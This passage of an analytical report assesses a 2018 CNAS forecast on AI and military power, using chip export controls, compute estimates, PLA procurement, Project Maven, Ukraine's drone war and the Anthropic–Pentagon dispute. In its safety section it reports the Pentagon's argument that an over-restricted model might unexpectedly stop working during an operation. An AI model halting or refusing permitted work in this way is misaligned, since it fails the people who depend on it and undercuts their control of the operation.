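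"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, each about two and a half times as powerful as an H100, would total nearly fifty times the limit.

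Two features may weaken the rule. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, and regulators may struggle to tell from outside what a rented chip is doing. It also gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, so many Chinese customers could continue as before until mid-February 2027.

The politics behind the rule are also unsettled. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a point of saying, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule came days after the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a leading advocate of selling chips to China. A former Commerce official told Reuters that policy was moving towards tighter controls, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

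### How much compute each country has

Nobody knows exactly how much computing power China has. The most detailed public estimate comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It converted every chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The measure ignores memory and software, so it undervalues the H20 and may overvalue Huawei's chips.

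| Source of China's compute | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis started from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached almost the same total. Its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

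The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Other estimates differ a lot, mostly because they count different things.

Rented chips make the largest difference. Without them, China's total drops to about 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. King considers the lower figure more likely, and the upper one is nearly everything available for rent worldwide. Rented chips can also appear in two countries' totals. If ByteDance uses a chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia, the chip counts toward the US total by ownership and toward China's by use.

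Smuggling is the next largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, nearly 50% more than ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch AI describes this as about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. That total is consistent with ChinaTalk's figures if Epoch AI excludes rented chips.

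King calculates that the main American cloud providers hold around 16 million H100-equivalents, about nine times what China owns by ChinaTalk's count. She also writes that China's projected ownership in 2026 is less than 5% of America's, which would mean America owns more than 20 times as much. The two figures need not conflict, because the second is a projection for a year in which American companies were buying chips very quickly.

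The gap appears smaller in counts of large computing clusters. In a 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. But the survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it recorded where machines were rather than who owned or used them. The chip counts are a better guide to national totals. The United States is well ahead by all of these methods.

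### Whether the controls work

Chinese companies provide some of the best evidence that the controls hold them back. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies sometimes exaggerate the harm regulation does them, but Lau had less reason to because he was speaking to investors, who do not like to hear about delays.

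Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips, which together have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s. If each had been an H100, China would own about 3.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.8 million. The real difference would have been smaller, because H100s cost more and Nvidia could not make enough of them, but even half of it would have been a large addition.

The opposing view is that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links tighter controls to faster Chinese chip production, and suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies' chips already make up half of the computing power that China owns. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that half. Alibaba announced a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, in September 2026.

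The timing alone cannot prove that the controls caused this growth, because China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015 and demand for AI chips rose everywhere after 2022. Some of the chips also contain parts made in Taiwan. Allen reported for CSIS in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei's Ascend 910B, and that Huawei had obtained them through intermediaries. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, and each 910C contains two dies. Together these chips would need about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC may have supplied most of them. If it did, Huawei's output so far owes more to poor enforcement of the controls than to progress in Chinese factories.

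Both views can be right over different periods. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to develop its own. So far, the evidence is stronger for reduced access. The success of domestic development depends on whether Chinese factories can make advanced chips in large numbers without TSMC.

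The report's forecast that organisations with more compute would have an advantage in building cutting-edge systems is *borne out*. American companies have about nine times as much compute as Chinese companies and are ahead of them, and Chinese companies expect delays when they lose compute. But the American lead is less than a year, which is smaller than the chip counts might suggest. One reason is that no single American developer has the whole national total, much of which serves ordinary customers. Another is that companies that are behind can learn from published methods, open models and, if the accusations are true, the output of the leaders' models.

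## Military procurement, official assessments and use in war

Talent and chips matter to an armed force only if it can use them, which depends on the 2018 report's other three elements: organisations able to adopt AI, public-private cooperation and willingness to act.

Military procurement, official assessments and use in war all provide weaker evidence than chip counts. Procurement notices show what an army wants and who sells it, but rarely whether the product works. Government assessments draw on secret intelligence, but the officials who write them often want bigger budgets or new restrictions. Combat shows that a system is in use, but usually only the side using it publishes figures on its effect.

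### What the PLA wants and what it buys

CNAS wrote that the PLA "aspires to leverage the AI revolution to leapfrog the United States". It quoted Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a senior PLA science official, who urged the army to "make a sharp turn to surpass", a Chinese metaphor based on overtaking on a bend. This part of the report built on work by Kania (2017), who studied Chinese-language military documents and found that some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow.

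The best evidence on purchases comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and focused on the 338 organisations that won at least two. Almost three-quarters of these were companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. However, eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. An earlier CSET study of 273 suppliers had also found that most were private companies founded after 2010.

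The three-quarters figure is a share of companies, not of contract money, and it excludes companies that won only one contract. McFaul and colleagues also think many of the apparently private companies have informal or hidden ties to the state.

The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that included a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Over two years that is roughly a tenth of one per cent of Chinese military spending, although classified contracts are missing and may be much larger. Purchases are growing. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (The study calls this a 16% increase, but its own counts give 20%.)

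Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied an earlier stage of procurement, when the PLA asks companies for proposals. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. These included requests for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles, software to identify submarines from sonar data, and a deepfake generator with a searchable library of faces, voices and text in at least ten languages.

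None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many gave the contractor only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any request led to a working product that the PLA adopted. The documents have since disappeared from the internet, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that the PLA had sought servers able to run the commercial language models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu (Z.ai), most recently in August, but could not say what the visitors discussed. The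 committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which gives them a reason to emphasise military links.

A military's use of a model is poor evidence that the developer is cooperating with it. Anyone can download open-weight models, and Chinese military researchers have also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*. The visits to Zhipu suggest cooperation more strongly than the servers do.

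Evidence is thinnest for fielded capability. China's military parade in September 2025 featured ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade shows that the vehicles exist, but it gives little information about their software. In its annual report of December 2025, the Pentagon called China's military build-up "historic" and said it made the United States increasingly vulnerable, according to Noury (2025), *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*. This judgment covers the whole PLA, so it does not isolate AI's contribution.

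Other analysts doubt that the PLA is ready to fight at all. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study informed by interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and elsewhere, includes a chapter on exploiting the PLA's weaknesses. The title is a Chinese term for what happens to an army that has not fought for a long time. China last fought a major war in 1979, so nobody has evidence of how its AI systems perform in one.

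Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese military writers for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found complaints about poor data, weak communications networks and inadequate testing. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also distrusts its officers' decision-making and hopes that AI will compensate for it. This is a bad sign by the reasoning of the 2018 report, which argued that technology is of limited use without people who are good at using it.

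The report described the PLA's ambition accurately. There is no public evidence that the PLA has leapfrogged the United States, but its official deadline for basically completing its modernisation is 2035, so it is too early to say whether it will.

### Project Maven

The 2018 report recommended that the government build on Project Maven. The Pentagon had started this programme in April 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, and a year later it was deploying the algorithms against Islamic State, according to CNAS's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018).

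Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018, a few weeks before CNAS published its report, the company said it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

Other companies carried on the work, mainly Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines imagery with other intelligence and speeds up choosing and striking targets. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to provide the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

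*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a more permanent place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

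The same official, Cameron Stanley, said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This is strong evidence that the military used Maven on a large scale, but weaker evidence of benefit, because the figure does not measure how many targets the system identified correctly or how many the military would have struck without it. American and allied aircraft dropped about 29,000 bombs and missiles in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war, long before Maven. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one target can take several bombs, but the Iraq campaign shows that a fast air campaign does not require AI.

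Pentagon officials also told Harper's conference audience that the department is short of secure computing power because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. They added that it is much better at using AI to find targets than to manage the supplies a long war would require.

### Did China have an edge in public-private integration?

The report based its claim of a Chinese edge on a contrast between China's military-civil fusion and the "cultural divides between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley". Google had recently withdrawn from Project Maven, which supported this view. Eight years later, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the divide had not closed.

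Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use its Claude models, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which takes these dates from a court opinion.

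The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Hegseth had used two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the one under the other law by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

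No major Chinese AI company has had a comparable public dispute with the PLA. But Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse, so their silence does not prove that they cooperate enthusiastically or well.

There is also a good case against the claim. Google and Anthropic attracted attention because they were exceptions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026 the US Army ordered $192 million of work from Palantir and Anduril on TITAN, a ground station for targeting intelligence (Lawrence, 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). That award alone is more than a third of the total value of the priced Chinese notices in CSET's two-year sample, although the sample omits secret contracts.

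Kania later became more cautious about China's military-civil integration. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), she and Lorand Laskai argued that American policymakers often overestimated how far the strategy had progressed. CSET's data does show hundreds of civilian suppliers at work by 2023, but not whether the strategy brought them in.

The claim is *partly borne out*. The report was right that some leading American companies would resist military work. It gave much less evidence that China's policy was already producing better cooperation in 2018, and later evidence does not show that it was.

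The dispute also complicates the sixth element, willingness to act. CNAS had imagined governments imposing the restrictions, and suggested that they might lose some power by doing so. In 2026 a private supplier wanted more restrictions than the American government did. The report treated each country as having a single level of willingness, but a democracy's government and its companies can disagree. The report called the effect on national power an open question, so this element is *too vague to score*.

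### Russia and the war in Ukraine

"Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence" put Russian investment in AI at only $12.5 million but suggested that Russia's defence industry might still matter. This hedged claim about Russian military AI is too vague to score, though the war in Ukraine shows how well the reasoning behind it held up.

The report's examples of Russian technology have mattered little. One was the T-14 Armata, a tank that might one day drive and fight by itself. In March 2024 the head of Rostec, the state company whose subsidiary makes the tank, said it was too expensive for the army to use in Ukraine.

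Cheap drones have mattered far more. Russia has launched thousands of Iranian-designed Geran-2 attack drones and has destroyed many Ukrainian vehicles and guns with the smaller Lancet. Their effect comes mostly from low cost and large numbers, and less from AI. Human pilots steer most short-range drones by video. When jamming cut their radio links, both sides began controlling some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which need no AI.

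AI has still reached the battlefield. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses image recognition to search for targets and carries an American Nvidia computer module to run it. Russia's defence industry therefore affected the war with a modest AI budget, but it relied on Iranian designs and foreign electronics.

### Image recognition and battle management

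The report was right that image recognition, which has commercial uses, would spread quickly. Russia and Ukraine both put it on cheap drones, and the PLA asks suppliers for many versions of it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised Ukrainian drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such wartime figures are hard to verify, but they explain why both armies want the technology.

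Battle management software also spread faster than the report expected. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and people on a shared digital map. Volunteers began building it before the CNAS report appeared. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. Probasco and colleagues list Delta, Maven and Israel's Lavender and Gospel as examples of AI-enabled decision support, although the Israeli systems mainly generate targets.

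The report seems to have drawn the line between civilian and military technology in the wrong place. Most of a battle management system consists of parts that many civilian companies also need, such as tools for putting live data on a map and sharing it securely, although no civilian company needs to direct artillery. Maven also moved from the civilian side of that line to the military side, since it began as image recognition.

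One fact in the report's favour is that the PLA was still asking companies for basic parts of such systems in 2023 and 2024, at least six years after Maven began. The United States may therefore have kept a lead over its main rival. The forecast is *partly borne out*.

### Why eight years may be too short

Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* argues that a general-purpose technology takes decades to spread through an armed force. If so, it is too early to judge AI's military effects. The paper also argues that many of these effects are indirect, because they come from a more productive civilian economy. An army cannot make much use of electricity until civilian industry provides generators, standard parts and trained electricians. Some of the largest effects occur away from the battlefield. The air forces of the Second World War, for example, needed huge amounts of aluminium, which takes a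 great deal of electricity to produce.

The first public power stations opened in 1882, and modern deep learning took off in 2012. Counting from those dates, AI in 2026 is roughly where electricity was in 1896, when Guglielmo Marconi had just applied for his first radio patent and radar was almost forty years away. The comparison depends heavily on the starting dates, and dating AI from the 1950s would give a very different answer.

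AI may well spread faster than electricity did. Maven doubled its users in about eight months, and no army could have expanded its electric wiring that quickly. But Ding and Dafoe would distinguish between giving people a new tool and reorganising around it, and the Pentagon's progress so far fits their theory. It has sped up targeting, which it already did, but has not yet rebuilt its supply system.

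One weakness of their argument is that it rests mainly on the history of one technology. Another is that it expects most effects to take decades, so it is almost impossible to refute after eight years. Even so, some claims in the CNAS report can already be checked, such as those about which armies have acquired a given kind of software. The larger claim, that leadership in AI will be critical to the balance of power, should stay open.

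### Safety and international norms

The report warned of a "race to the bottom in AI safety", in which countries neglect reliability because they want to be first. It described this only as a risk, so the forecast is *too vague to score*. The Anthropic case shows that such a race would be hard to recognise, because both sides made safety arguments. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. According to Defense News, the Pentagon argued, and the appeals court accepted, that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

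CNAS also urged the United States to lead on norms for military AI, and for a while the country did. In February 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Its guidelines for governments are to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined. Horowitz, by then at the Pentagon, promoted it.

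Support for wider agreements has since weakened. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at a summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did not.

The United States and China have turned to direct talks instead. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. It is therefore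 unclear whether "involved" means that a person must approve each strike or only supervise the system that chooses them.
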